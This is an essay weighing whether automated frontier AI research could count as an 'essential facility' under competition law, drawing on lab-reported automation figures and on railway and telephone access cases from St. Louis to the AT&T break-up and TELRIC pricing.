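# Treating frontier AI research automation as an essential facility under competition law

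## What would it mean to treat automated AI research as an essential facility?

The essential facilities doctrine in competition law sometimes requires a dominant firm to give rivals access to an input it controls. Such an input is an essential facility if rivals need it to compete and cannot reasonably duplicate it. The classic examples are physical, such as a rail terminal or a telephone exchange.

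Automated AI research means AI systems doing AI research and development (having ideas, writing code, running experiments, evaluating results) with little human labour. A few companies hold the strongest of these systems internally and use them to build the next ones. Treating automated AI research as an essential facility would mean holding that those companies must give others access on some terms. As of December 2026 no court appears to have applied the doctrine this way, so anyone asking whether it fits has to reason from older cases about very different things.

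### How much of AI research AI systems now do

AI systems have taken over some research tasks much faster than others. Epoch AI, a research group, divides the work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running the training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines "automatability" as the point where AI can make improvements on its own at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. The paper adds that a company could pass that point and still employ people, because of regulation or slow adoption. No leading lab (a company that trains the most capable models at a given time) reports having passed it.

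The labs report a steep rise in the automation of their R&D. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects the main figures, including two from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. AI systems wrote a low single-digit share of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% of it in May 2026. The share of R&D work that they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Several of the paper's co-authors work at Anthropic or OpenAI, so this is partly the industry's description of itself.

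The 80% figure for code comes from Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The company counts lines that enter its production code, but its method for tracing them to Claude has gaps, and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools, so 80% probably understates the share of code that people no longer type. Lines of code are also a poor measure of research. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which offers the public three measures: how much of the R&D AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes.

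The gap between 80% and 26% matters more here than either figure. If an engineer specifies a change, has Claude write it and corrects it twice along the way, that work presumably counts toward the 80% but not the 26%. Engineers still direct most of the work, even though Claude writes most of the code.

Anthropic's own tests fit that reading. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speedup depends a lot on how much slack the starting code has, so the comparison between models is more informative than the number itself. In a more open exercise, agents built on Claude worked on whether a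 weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

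The models look weakest at choosing the next step. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had gone off on a detour, showed models only what came before, and had another copy of Claude judge whose next step was better. Mythos Preview beat the human 64% of the time, but this selection of moments favored the models. On 127 others, where the human's move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

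OpenAI describes much the same division of labour in *Research acceleration* (2026). It says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. In mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, whereas before June agents had worked less in total than humans. But more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents produced. Chan and colleagues report that Google says its staff use AI to varying degrees in almost all work on code, technical design and research ideas.

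Nearly all of this is what companies have chosen to publish about themselves. The closest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with some 80% of the current acceleration. The twofold estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks and drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included, and METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. Still, METR is confident that faster growth in training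 compute does not explain the change.

### Why the loop matters to rivals

Many firms use their own products. Lathe makers use their own lathes, and better chips run the software that designs the next chips. Chan and colleagues, who also mention the chip example, say AI differs in how much of the work on its own successor it could come to do. AI also differs in speed, because a better model can start work on the next model almost at once, while a better chip design has to wait for factories, often for years.

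Each generation of the best research tool is built with the previous one, and the owner uses it first. Lawyers and policy researchers use the term "internal deployment" for a lab's use of a model inside the company, whether or not it ever sells the model. Anthropic's charts list internal access to Mythos Preview separately from its release. An outsider who buys a model the day it goes on sale is starting with a tool that the owner's researchers already know. Some tools may never go on sale, and Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could take place without anyone outside the company being able to see it.

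A head start of this kind is clearly valuable, but it won't necessarily grow. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback is not yet strong enough to keep research accelerating by itself. If rivals can repeat a leader's work cheaply a few months later, the leader has an ordinary advantage rather than a bottleneck, and nobody else has a right to share it.

### The vocabulary of competition law

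Suppose an island has one jetty, and the jetty's owner also runs the only ferry to the mainland. A fisherman buys a larger boat and wants to carry passengers too, but to do that he has to land at the jetty.

If there is nowhere else to land, the owner can set the landing fee largely without regard to competitors or customers. This power is called dominance, or monopoly power in the US. Dominance is lawful, since a firm may have gained it through luck or by being the only one willing to build. Competition law applies to how the firm uses it.

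Suppose the owner turns the fisherman away. This is a refusal to deal. Offering him access for a landing fee higher than the price of a ferry ticket would also be a refusal to deal, because terms that bad have the same effect. The fisherman is the access seeker. The market he hopes to compete in, passenger trips to the mainland, is the downstream market, because landing rights are an input to it.

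A firm may normally refuse a customer without breaking the law. When a court or regulator orders the owner of a jetty to let a fisherman land there, it imposes a duty to deal. Whether it should do so depends heavily on the fisherman's alternatives. He might be able to put passengers ashore on a beach at high tide, or share the cost of a second jetty with two neighbours. European lawyers call the requirement indispensability, meaning that a competitor has no actual or potential substitute for the facility. A worse landing place still counts as a substitute. American and European courts set different limits on the duty to deal, but both keep it narrow.

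Somebody built the jetty with their own money, and might not have done so if the law had promised its use to every later arrival. A fisherman who can demand a berth also has less reason to build his own. The islanders, who are paying monopoly fares, may still feel that the owner should obviously have to share the jetty. Most of the dispute over the doctrine is about how much weight to give these disincentives to build.

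The jetty is a useful analogy for a research system up to a point. It has a limited number of berths, as a lab has limited computing power, and its owner competes with the people who want to use it. But a jetty stays the same from year to year and plays no part in building other jetties. Automated AI research uses AI models as an input, and its downstream market is at least partly the market for AI models. The owner therefore fears that a rival who gains access to the facility could use it to build a replacement for it, as the rival hopes to do.

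### A judgment afterwards or a rule beforehand

There are two ways to get the fisherman onto the jetty, and people who argue about access to AI often run them together.

A competition case begins when a firm that was refused access, or a public authority, challenges the owner's conduct. A court or an authority then decides whether the owner was dominant, whether the refusal harmed competition and what the remedy should be. The main provision in the United States is section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890, and in the European Union it is Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Neither mentions facilities, but both are general enough to cover industries that legislators had not foreseen. The complainant gets a judgment on one firm's conduct, usually well after the event.

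Sector regulation instead sets the terms of access in advance. The island council passes a by-law allowing any seaworthy boat to land for a fee per metre of hull, and appoints a harbourmaster to enforce it. Nobody needs to prove that the owner did anything wrong, and the fisherman benefits greatly from knowing the fee before he buys the boat. The drawbacks are that the council must get the fee right beforehand and that the by-law burdens owners who would have behaved decently anyway.

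The difference in timing matters unusually much for AI. Anthropic reports that the length of task a model can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months. If that trend held, it would double nine times during a three-year lawsuit, and the winner would gain access to an obsolete system unless the order also covered its successors. A rule made beforehand avoids this problem, but the people who write it have to guess which systems will matter.

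Chan and colleagues propose only regulatory measures: standard reports on how far labs have automated their research, outside auditors, and tools to slow a runaway acceleration. Labs would owe these duties to the public and to governments, and a rival lab's position would be largely unchanged. Chan and colleagues do recognise that such powers could affect competition, since badly designed ones might let a government hold back every developer except a favoured company.

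### Five candidates for "the facility"

"Access to automated AI research" is less clearly defined than access to a jetty. It could mean access to at least five different things, some of which have different owners, and an argument that works for one may fail for another.

The most familiar candidate is a model that a lab already sells through an interface. Customers' programs send requests to the model over the internet, while the model stays on machines the lab controls. Start-ups that build research agents on another company's model depend on this access, as do university groups that want to run experiments with a frontier system. A lab could refuse access by cutting customers off, capping use, banning certain purposes or charging a high price. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of model output a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth more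 than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is at least $150,000 a year for the median researcher and $1.75 million for each of the heaviest users, which few university departments could pay. However, high prices alone make a weak refusal case because the model is still on sale.

Rival labs would care more about the unreleased internal model. The lab supplies it to no one outside, so there are no customers, prices or discontinued supply to compare the refusal with. Access would mainly save the rival time, since many internal models eventually reach the market in some form. A government might want access to the same model to test it before the lab uses it.

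A rival might ask for the full research system, including the agents, tools and infrastructure used to do research with the model, because the model is only one part of a research operation. At Anthropic, agents hand work to other agents, and an automated reviewer reads every proposed change to the codebase. OpenAI reports that its agents have become so good at troubleshooting internal research infrastructure that one team stopped holding office hours to help colleagues. These details suggest that such a system would be hard to lend. Much of its value comes from how well it fits one company's code and clusters, so an outsider would need either to work inside those or to receive a copy and rebuild everything around it. A well-funded rival or a government with a national research programme could perhaps do that. A start-up would more likely want to rent the system by the hour, if anyone offered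 it.

Automated research also depends on computing power. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at running costs like today's, the computing power available to a single frontier developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers; the leading companies now employ thousands. A start-up or university with excellent ideas may therefore be held back by a lack of chips. But the leading developers often don't own this facility. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at just 20 to 30% of global AI computing power in 2025, so an access seeker might do better to approach a cloud company. Like a berth at the jetty, computing power used by one firm is unavailable to others at the same time. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons in August 2026, the computing power that went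 to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning workloads it analysed fell by 59.2% in the following week, and extra work on other models took up about 85% of what that freed. A leading lab has little idle capacity, so an order to share would cut into its own research.

Findings have no such limit. A finding might be a more efficient training method, a better way of making synthetic data, or the knowledge that some promising idea does not work. Any number of labs can use it at once, and the first lab still has it. But a lab cannot take back a finding it has shared, so a mistaken access order could not be undone. Anthropic, which had the right to redact METR's assessment, struck out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is evidence that a lab thinks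 its knowledge would help its rivals. It is weaker evidence that they need it, because a rival may well find the same thing by itself a few months later, and every firm with trade secrets could say something similar. Rival labs would be the keenest to seek access to findings. Universities would want them too, and would probably publish them.

A claim for access depends as much on who is asking as on what they ask for. The doctrine exists for firms that want to sell something in competition with the owner, as a rival lab and many start-ups do. A university mostly wants to do science, so unless it can show that the refusal shuts it out of a market, its complaint, however reasonable, is about research policy, and a public computing programme would address it better than a lawsuit. The doctrine is also a poor fit for a government that wants to inspect a model before its developer deploys it internally.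 The government has no downstream market to enter and would need a statute giving it the right to inspect.

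## What did access duties on the railways establish?

Twenty-four railroads reached St. Louis around 1900, but none ran through it. About half stopped across from the city, on the Illinois side of the Mississippi. To deliver a car in St. Louis or pass it to a western line, these railroads needed someone to take it over the river, and after 1902 one company controlled nearly every crossing. Lawyers usually trace the essential facilities doctrine to the U.S. Supreme Court's judgment on that company, *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912), although the doctrine took shape only decades later.

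### Fourteen owners and one crossing

Six railroads and the financier Jay Gould set up the Terminal Railroad Association in 1889, starting with the Eads Bridge, the main station and the tracks connecting them. A competing crossing, the Merchants' Bridge, opened in 1890. Congress had tried to keep that bridge independent by barring shareholders in other bridge companies from owning its stock, but it later dropped the bar, and the association took control of the bridge in 1893. The biggest remaining competitor was the Wiggins Ferry Company, which could carry 1,200 railroad cars a day. When the Rock Island railroad tried to buy the ferry company in 1902 to get its own route into the city, the association bid against it, and the Rock Island ended up as a co-owner of the association. *Terminal Railroad Revisited* (Reiffen and Kleit, 1989) puts the average price of the ferry company's shares at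 about $782, when the government thought they were worth $300.

By the time the government sued in 1905, the association had fourteen owners. Each chose one director, and a new owner could join only if all the existing owners agreed. The owners had also promised to send all their cross-river traffic over the association's lines, so a competing crossing would have struggled to find customers. The other ten railroads apparently paid the same charges as the owners, but no contract entitled them to those charges.

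Any railroad that paid the toll could use the bridges, but reaching them was difficult. Steep hills stand close to the river on the Missouri side, and the one narrow valley leading west was already full of track, so whoever owned the short connecting lines decided who could cross. A railroad could in theory have built its own bridge and connections, but the owners' lawyers, defending joint operation, told the Court that the cost to any one company was "prohibitive". The Court used this as evidence that the other railroads had no choice.

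### Why the Court ordered sharing

The government wanted the association broken up. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the owners had violated section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements between separate firms, and section 2, which covers monopolisation. But it also thought that a unified terminal system was very useful to the public, and that this one was illegal because only some of the railroads that had to use it controlled it.

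The Supreme Court told the owners to rewrite their contracts. Any existing or future railroad could become a co-owner on equal terms, or use the terminals without buying in, at charges as close as possible to those the owners paid. The owners had to drop both their promise to use only the association's lines and a surcharge on some freight from within about a hundred miles. The district court would hear disputes over access, while the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, kept its power over rates. If the parties could not agree on a plan, the district court would split the three systems instead.

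Maurer and Scotchmer, in *The Essential Facilities Doctrine*, see the doctrine's original purpose as keeping the benefits of joint operation without letting a cartel capture them. They note that equal terms can still be expensive, because a group of owners can charge everyone, themselves included, a monopoly price and then divide the profit. In their view, pricing at cost did much to prevent this. The owners' contracts limited charges to the association's costs, and the association had never paid a dividend, but the Court found nothing that would stop it from paying one later.

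For AI, it matters a great deal whether one lab or several control the research system. If three leading labs put their research agents into a jointly owned company and admitted new members only by unanimous vote, the result would look a lot like the St. Louis railway arrangement. A court could treat it as an agreement among competitors and base a newcomer's terms on those the members had already given one another. A single lab that builds a research system for its own use has made no such agreement, and US courts are much more reluctant to make one firm deal with a rival.

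The St. Louis owners had also bought up crossings that used to compete. Breaking up the association would have restored the crossings' independence, so ordering it to share was the milder remedy. A system that a lab built itself has no formerly independent parts to restore. Anyone citing *Terminal Railroad* against a single lab has to overcome both differences. Even a joint venture might not have to share, since the Court said that companies can ordinarily combine to build a terminal for their exclusive use because outsiders can build their own. The Court based its decision largely on the "extraordinary" situation at St. Louis.

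### Had anyone been shut out?

It is unclear how much exclusion there had been, even though the case founded a doctrine about access. Reiffen and Kleit reviewed the court record and found no accusation that the association had refused to serve a railroad. A former general manager, testifying for the government, said that the terminals were open to all on exactly the same terms.

They think economic theory explains why. Every freight car crossing the river needs exactly one crossing, so a monopolist can collect the whole monopoly profit through the crossing charge and gains nothing by turning away a railroad that would pay it. The association's prices fit this account. It charged two cents per hundred pounds on goods going into or out of St. Louis, but did not impose a similar charge on goods passing through, which could have crossed the river elsewhere. It also exempted traffic to and from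 much of the South, which had a good alternative in the bridge at Memphis. On this reading, the harm came from the mergers that had created the monopoly, and the obvious remedy was to undo them.

The argument works for freight cars but applies poorly to AI research. It depends on customers being unable to use less of the monopolised input when its price rises, whereas a lab can replace some automated research with more human researchers. It also doesn't account for a lab's fear of helping a rival build a replacement. Because of that fear, a lab, unlike a bridge owner, has a reason to refuse even a customer who pays the full monopoly price.

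In *The “Rule of Reason” and an Unnatural Monopoly* (2022), the historian John K. Brown disputes the facts that both the Court and its critics relied on. He writes that an electric railway called the Illinois Traction System asked in 1906 to connect its tracks to the Merchants' Bridge, and the association refused. The company then built its own crossing, the McKinley Bridge, which opened in September 1910, more than a year and a half before the Supreme Court held that no railroad could enter St. Louis without the association. Brown found only one passing reference to the company in the 3,079-page trial record.

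If Brown is right, the association did shut out a firm, which then duplicated the facility by building a new bridge. That doesn't prove that all ten outside railroads could have afforded one, and this bridge opened about four years after the refusal. Still, the Court might have been more sceptical of the word "prohibitive". Neither side had much reason to challenge it, because the government wanted to show that the other railroads were trapped and the owners wanted to justify a single system. A court hearing an AI case could face the same problem if a lab and its accuser both benefit from describing the lab's technology as unmatched.

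### What happened after the order

The owners chose to keep the association together. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's final decree of 1914, *United States of America vs. The Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis*, confined the association to terminal work, so it could not also act as a railroad. In 1917 the same court relaxed this a little and let it carry purely local traffic on its own lines. The 1914 decree also sensibly limited delay by letting a railroad in a dispute over admission get in at once if it posted security. That is safe with a terminal, because a court can later shut the railroad out again, but it would be much riskier with a copy of an AI model.

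Few railroads seem to have wanted a share. Reiffen and Kleit found one new owner by 1914, while Brown writes that the next applicant came only after 17 years. The U.S. Supreme Court's list of owners in a 1924 ruling fits Reiffen and Kleit's account better, since it includes the St. Louis Southwestern, which was not among the original defendants. On either account, the right to join changed little for most outsiders, so the association's lawyer had good reason to call the 1912 decision "a great victory".

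The decree's effect on prices is harder to judge. The association's accounting profit fell from an average of 19.5% of revenue in fiscal years 1906 to 1909 to 8.3% in 1910 to 1914, but nearly all of that second period came before the final decree. Reiffen and Kleit warn that removing the charge on St. Louis freight probably encouraged the association to charge more for other freight.

The 1924 ruling arose from a dispute among the owners. Four of them, with lines west of the river, complained that they were paying transfer charges on westbound freight that the eastern owners should have paid. The district court agreed and held the association and the eastern lines in contempt. The Supreme Court reversed because the decree did not fix the charges, and setting rates was a legislative job that belonged to the Interstate Commerce Commission. The antitrust court had decided who could use the terminals,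 but a regulator had to decide what they paid. A court that ordered access to automated AI research would likewise have to find a body to set the charges, or set them itself.

The St. Louis decree was still in force in April 2019, long after the market it was written for had disappeared. That month, the U.S. Department of Justice asked a court to end fourteen old antitrust judgments, including this one (*United States of America v. M. J. Elliott, et al*, 2019). For the St. Louis decree, the department cited the decree's age and the large changes in railway regulation since 1914.

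### The common carrier's duty

Railroads also had an older duty as common carriers, which offer transport to the public and must carry for anyone who pays a reasonable charge. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 wrote this duty into federal law. It set up the Interstate Commerce Commission, required reasonable rates, banned unjust discrimination between customers, and made railroads publish their prices.

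Congress imposed this duty in advance on every interstate railroad, including small ones with plenty of competition, whereas the St. Louis order bound only the defendants. The Act also did more for shippers than for competing railroads. Railroads had to exchange traffic with connecting lines, but Congress expressly exempted them from having to share their tracks or terminals with a competitor.

Enforcement was weak at first. Reiffen and Kleit note that the Commission could not enforce maximum rates until 1906 or minimum rates until 1920. In 1895 it had to press the Attorney General to investigate alleged price-fixing by the St. Louis bridge companies. According to Brown, the grand jury indicted nobody.

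A common carrier rule for AI would suit a model that a lab already sells. The lab would have to serve a competing start-up on the same terms as its other customers. The rule would do little about an unreleased internal model, because a carrier takes on this duty by offering a service to the public.

### When the owner tears up the track

In 2008 the Polish oil company PKN Orlen planned to use a different train operator to carry freight from its refinery in Mažeikiai, Lithuania, to a Latvian port. The route included a 19-kilometre line across the border. Polskie Radio reports that the Lithuanian national railway dismantled the line that October, leaving Orlen with a much longer route. The European Commission fined the railway nearly €28 million in 2017. The EU's General Court reduced the fine to about €20 million, and the EU's top court upheld that amount in January 2023 (Court of Justice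 of the European Union, *Abuse of a dominant position*, 2023).

Lithuanian Railways had removed the track, which made the track useless to the company as well as to its competitors. The judges therefore treated the removal as "an independent form of abuse" (The Baltic Times, *EU's top court upholds EC's EUR 20 million fine on Lithuanian Railways*) rather than a refusal of access, so they did not apply the Bronner test, the strict European standard for such refusals.

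Ownership of the track also mattered, because the strict test protects an owner's property and its incentive to invest, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. Here the state owned the track, and the railway already had a duty to give others access, as White & Case's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the essential facilities doctrine* points out. The railway said the line was in poor condition, but as the line's dominant manager, it should have kept the track fit to reopen at short notice.

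The closest AI equivalent would be a company that runs a publicly owned computing cluster and dismantles it just before a competitor is due to start work there. A lab that deleted a model it had developed with its own money would have a much better defence, because the investment argument would apply again.

### Reaching a second railroad

American railways still argue about access. Many factories and grain elevators connect to only one railroad. Under reciprocal switching, that railroad moves the customer's cars to a nearby junction for a fee, and a second railroad takes them from there. Congress largely deregulated the industry in 1980 but let the regulator order such switching. Economists disagreed about whether the regulator should do so. Kleit (1989), for example, argued in *An Analysis of Vertical Relationships Among Railroads* that competitive access should not be an antitrust concern.

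Under rules from the 1980s, a shipper had to show that its railroad had behaved anticompetitively, which proved very hard. In April 2024 the Surface Transportation Board, which had replaced the Commission, adopted a rule that instead let a shipper served by one railroad ask for switching if that railroad missed set standards for punctuality, transit time or local pickup and delivery. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit struck the rule down in July 2025. It held that the Board could not order switching on this basis without first finding that the service was inadequate. The Board was a specialist regulator with good data on train times, but its new trigger still failed in court, and the older rules stayed in place.

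### Why railways suited access duties

Nachbar (2023), in *Essential Facilities and the Law of the Hammer*, argues that access duties work only where the need for access, and what counts as access, stay fairly stable. Both were mostly stable on the railways. The St. Louis bottleneck depended on fixed geography, a river and hills, while an AI model can run in any data centre with enough suitable chips. The bridges changed little in the more than eight years between the government's suit and the final decree, but a model would have gone through many generations in that time. Taking a loaded car across a river is a standard service whoever sends it, but a research agent's work varies with the user's code, data and question. Capacity is the closest match, since a regulator could count hours of chip time much as it counts freight cars, but it would be far harder to determine how much research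 an hour should produce.

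## What happened when telephone monopolies had to open their networks?

The St. Louis order bound a group of railroads that had bought up competing crossings. Maurer and Scotchmer point out that courts later extended compulsory sharing to assets that had never had separate owners, and to regulated utilities such as telephones. The American telephone cases are therefore closer to the situation of a single AI lab than the railroad case is. AT&T alone controlled most of the country's local telephone lines, and it competed with the firms that needed them.

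### Why MCI needed AT&T's wires

In 1963 the company that became MCI asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, for permission to run a private telephone link between Chicago and St. Louis for business customers. Microwave towers would carry calls between a terminal in each city. But to connect the terminals to customers' offices, MCI needed the wires under the street, which belonged to AT&T's local companies.

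The FCC approved MCI's link in 1969. Two years later it opened the field to other "specialized" carriers, without defining which services they could sell or what AT&T had to connect. AT&T agreed to connect lines that simply joined two offices but refused connections through its local switches. MCI needed those connections to sell services such as a line giving a company a local number in a distant city.

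MCI had raised $110 million by June 1972 to build a national network, and it negotiated with AT&T for most of the following year. According to *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (Cudahy, 1983), the federal appeals court's opinion in the antitrust case that followed, AT&T decided in August 1973, during the talks, to file its connection terms with 49 state commissions without telling MCI. The FCC rejected this move. On December 31, a federal court ordered AT&T to make the connections, and AT&T did so, but an appeals court reversed the order on April 15, 1974. The next day AT&T told its local companies to cut off MCI's customers at 24 hours' notice. A week later the FCC ordered AT&T to restore the connections, and AT&T complied within ten days.

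By then MCI had put off building 15 of its 34 planned routes and dismissed almost a third of its staff.

### The four elements

MCI had sued AT&T in March 1974, and in 1980 a jury found for MCI on ten charges. AT&T appealed to the Seventh Circuit, which set out a test for essential facilities that most other federal appeals courts later adopted. A plaintiff must show that a monopolist controls the essential facility, that a competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it, that the monopolist denied the competitor use of it, and that the monopolist could feasibly have provided it. The court took these requirements from a 1977 case about a football stadium in Washington.

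AT&T's local lines met all four elements. AT&T had complete control of the lines MCI needed. Duplicating them would have meant laying millions of miles of cable, and no regulator would have authorised such waste. AT&T admitted refusing to connect MCI and argued only that it had no duty to do so. It showed no technical or business reason for refusing, and its quick compliance with the FCC's order suggests that it had none.

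The first element assumes that the facility is essential, so in practice the test depends mostly on the second, as another part of the same case shows. MCI also wanted to connect its long-distance lines to AT&T's so that it could sell calls to cities it had not yet reached. The jury found for MCI on this too, but the appeals court reversed because MCI had offered no evidence that long-distance lines were impractical to duplicate, and building them was MCI's main business.

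A rival AI lab that is training its own frontier models and building its own research agents would also struggle to argue that nobody can duplicate the leader's system, whereas MCI won on the part of the network that it was not trying to build.

AT&T could also have escaped liability by showing that it believed in good faith that regulatory policy required the refusal. The jury, which had seen internal documents about "buying time" through "delaying tactics", did not accept this defense. If a lab refused access on safety grounds, lawyers would probably search its documents for similar evidence.

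### What MCI won

The jury awarded MCI $600 million, which the law automatically tripled to $1.8 billion. The appeals court set the award aside. MCI had calculated its lost profits as if all 22 of the practices it complained about were illegal, but only seven findings of liability survived. Some of the losses came from AT&T's lawful low prices for large customers, and the jury could not use MCI's study to subtract those losses.

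A second jury awarded MCI $37.7 million in 1985, or $113.1 million after tripling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *MCI's Damage Award Only $37.7 Million in AT&T Antitrust Case*. MCI had asked for $5.8 billion before tripling. The jury awarded no damages for Execunet, the ordinary long-distance service that became MCI's main business, which did not exist when AT&T broke the law.

The FCC got MCI its connections in 1974, and MCI won damages in its antitrust case eleven years later. An AI company shut out of a research system would have even more trouble proving its losses, because it would have to show which models it would have built and what they would have earned against lawful competition.

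### Why the government chose separation

The U.S. Department of Justice sued AT&T in November 1974, using MCI's suit as a model, according to Hagley's *Taking on AT&T*. The trial began in 1981 and had almost finished when the two sides settled in January 1982. AT&T agreed to give up the local operations of its 22 operating companies but kept long distance, equipment manufacturing and its research arm, Bell Laboratories. The local companies had to offer every long-distance carrier access equal in type, quality and price to what AT&T got, and could not sell long-distance service themselves.

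The trial judge, Harold Greene, had to decide whether the settlement was in the public interest. In August 1982, in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*, he compared it with leaving AT&T whole under a detailed injunction. He doubted that anyone could draft one, because an order specific enough to enforce would have missed AT&T's next anticompetitive tactic. The evidence suggested that for thirty years AT&T had moved from one such tactic to another as regulators, courts or new technology closed each one off.

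Greene worried more about enforcement. Two former heads of the FCC bureau in charge of AT&T testified that the agency had never been able to regulate the company effectively. Court-appointed supervisors would need a vast staff, and Greene saw no reason to expect them to do better than the FCC. Separating local service from long distance removed the motive to obstruct competitors, because a local company with no long-distance business gained nothing by giving MCI a bad connection.

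He also considered splitting off Bell Laboratories and the equipment business. AT&T would still have owned the local lines and had a reason to misuse them. The split might also have damaged the research, since he accepted that the laboratory had benefited from its ties to a manufacturer and to telephone companies. A leading AI lab would make the same argument against a break-up, probably with more force. A separate research company could rent its system to anyone, but it would still have a conflict of interest unless it stopped selling models, which are what the system produces.

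AT&T's break-up took effect on January 1, 1984. Three years later the FCC's chairman said that long-distance rates had fallen 30% while local rates had risen by about $5 a month on average, according to a news report collected by the Congressional Research Service (1987). A consumer group calculated that residential customers had lost more on local service than they had gained on long distance. Local rates rose partly because AT&T had used its long-distance profits to keep them low, and competition made that difficult. Customers also reported being less satisfied with their service, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*.

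### Leasing the network in pieces

The break-up opened long distance to competition but left local service as a set of regional monopolies. Congress tried to open those too with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The established local companies had to connect with new entrants, sell them retail services at a wholesale discount, and lease them individual parts of the network, called unbundled network elements. The most important was the loop, the line from a customer's home to the local exchange. An entrant could lease only the loop and connect it to its own switch, or lease the loop, switch and transport together and run a telephone company with hardly any network of its own.

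An entrant did not have to prove monopolisation or meet the four-part test. For most network elements, the FCC had to consider whether lack of access would "impair" the entrant's ability to offer service, a much looser standard than indispensability. Congress also gave the regional Bell companies a reason to cooperate by barring them from selling long-distance service in their home regions until they showed the FCC that they had opened their local networks.

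The Act said that the price of an element should be based on cost and could include a reasonable profit. It did not say which cost. The FCC chose total element long-run incremental cost, or TELRIC. This is what the element would cost to provide today with the most efficient technology available, keeping only the existing locations of the company's exchanges. What the company had actually spent did not matter. The price also covered a share of common costs, such as management. In words:

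monthly price per line = (yearly depreciation + yearly return on capital + yearly running costs + share of common costs) ÷ (lines in use × 12)

Suppose an efficient new set of loops for a town would cost $6 million and last 20 years. Depreciation is $300,000 a year, and a 10% return on the full investment is $600,000. Running costs of $180,000 and common costs of $120,000 bring the annual total to $1.2 million. With 10,000 lines in use, the price is $10 per line per month.

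Now suppose the company had recorded the same loops in its books at $9 million. With the other assumptions unchanged, the price would be $13.75. The established companies thought it unfair to lease out their networks at prices based on the cost of a hypothetical one. Defenders of TELRIC replied that companies in a competitive market can't charge customers for outdated equipment or old mistakes. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the method in 2002.

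Minor assumptions could still change the price a lot. If the regulator in this example expected only 8,000 lines to be in use, the price would rise from $10 to $12.50. State commissions settled such questions in long hearings. The established companies relied on their own computer models of a network, while AT&T and MCI, which now both wanted access to other companies' lines, sponsored a competing one.

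Access on these terms needed a permanent regulator with detailed cost data and the power to demand more of it. But Cudahy notes that the FCC could investigate only a small share of the 1,371 rate filings, totaling 11,491 pages, that it received in the twelve months to August 1975. By 1996 regulators had decades of experience with telephone accounts, and loops are fairly standard. No agency appears to have comparable data on the cost of an AI research system. TELRIC would also be harsh on a lab if the cost of matching last year's system fell quickly, because the access price would fall too, regardless of what the lab had spent.

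### The peak and the retreat

Leasing grew quickly. In the second half of 2002, the number of lines that entrants leased together with switching rose from 7.5 million to 10.2 million, according to FCC figures reported by the trade publication Converge Digest. It peaked at 17.1 million in June 2004, according to the FCC's *Federal Communications Commission Releases Data on Local Telephone Competition* (2004). Entrants leased about 4.3 million more loops without switching, for a total of roughly 21.4 million leased lines. They served 32 million lines by all methods, or 17.8% of the national total, but only 23% of those ran over their own loops.

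Courts had been rejecting parts of the FCC's sharing rules for years. In 1999 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to set a pricing method but rejected its list of network elements that incumbents had to share, because the FCC had not properly considered whether entrants could get them elsewhere. The federal appeals court in Washington struck down further versions of the list in 2002 and March 2004. In *Trinko* (January 2004), the Supreme Court declined to add an antitrust duty to share on top of the duties in the 1996 Telecommunications Act.

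In December 2004 the FCC stopped requiring established telephone companies to lease switching to entrants serving homes and small businesses. According to a summary on FindLaw, it reasoned that entrants could profitably use their own switches and that the established companies could now move customers' loops to those switches without noticeable interruption. Entrants could no longer order new switching under the old rules. The FCC (2004) announcement gave them twelve months to move existing customers, during which they would generally pay the old rate plus one dollar a month. The FCC said it wanted both sides to have a reason to invest, though economists still disagree about how much the leasing rules had discouraged investment.

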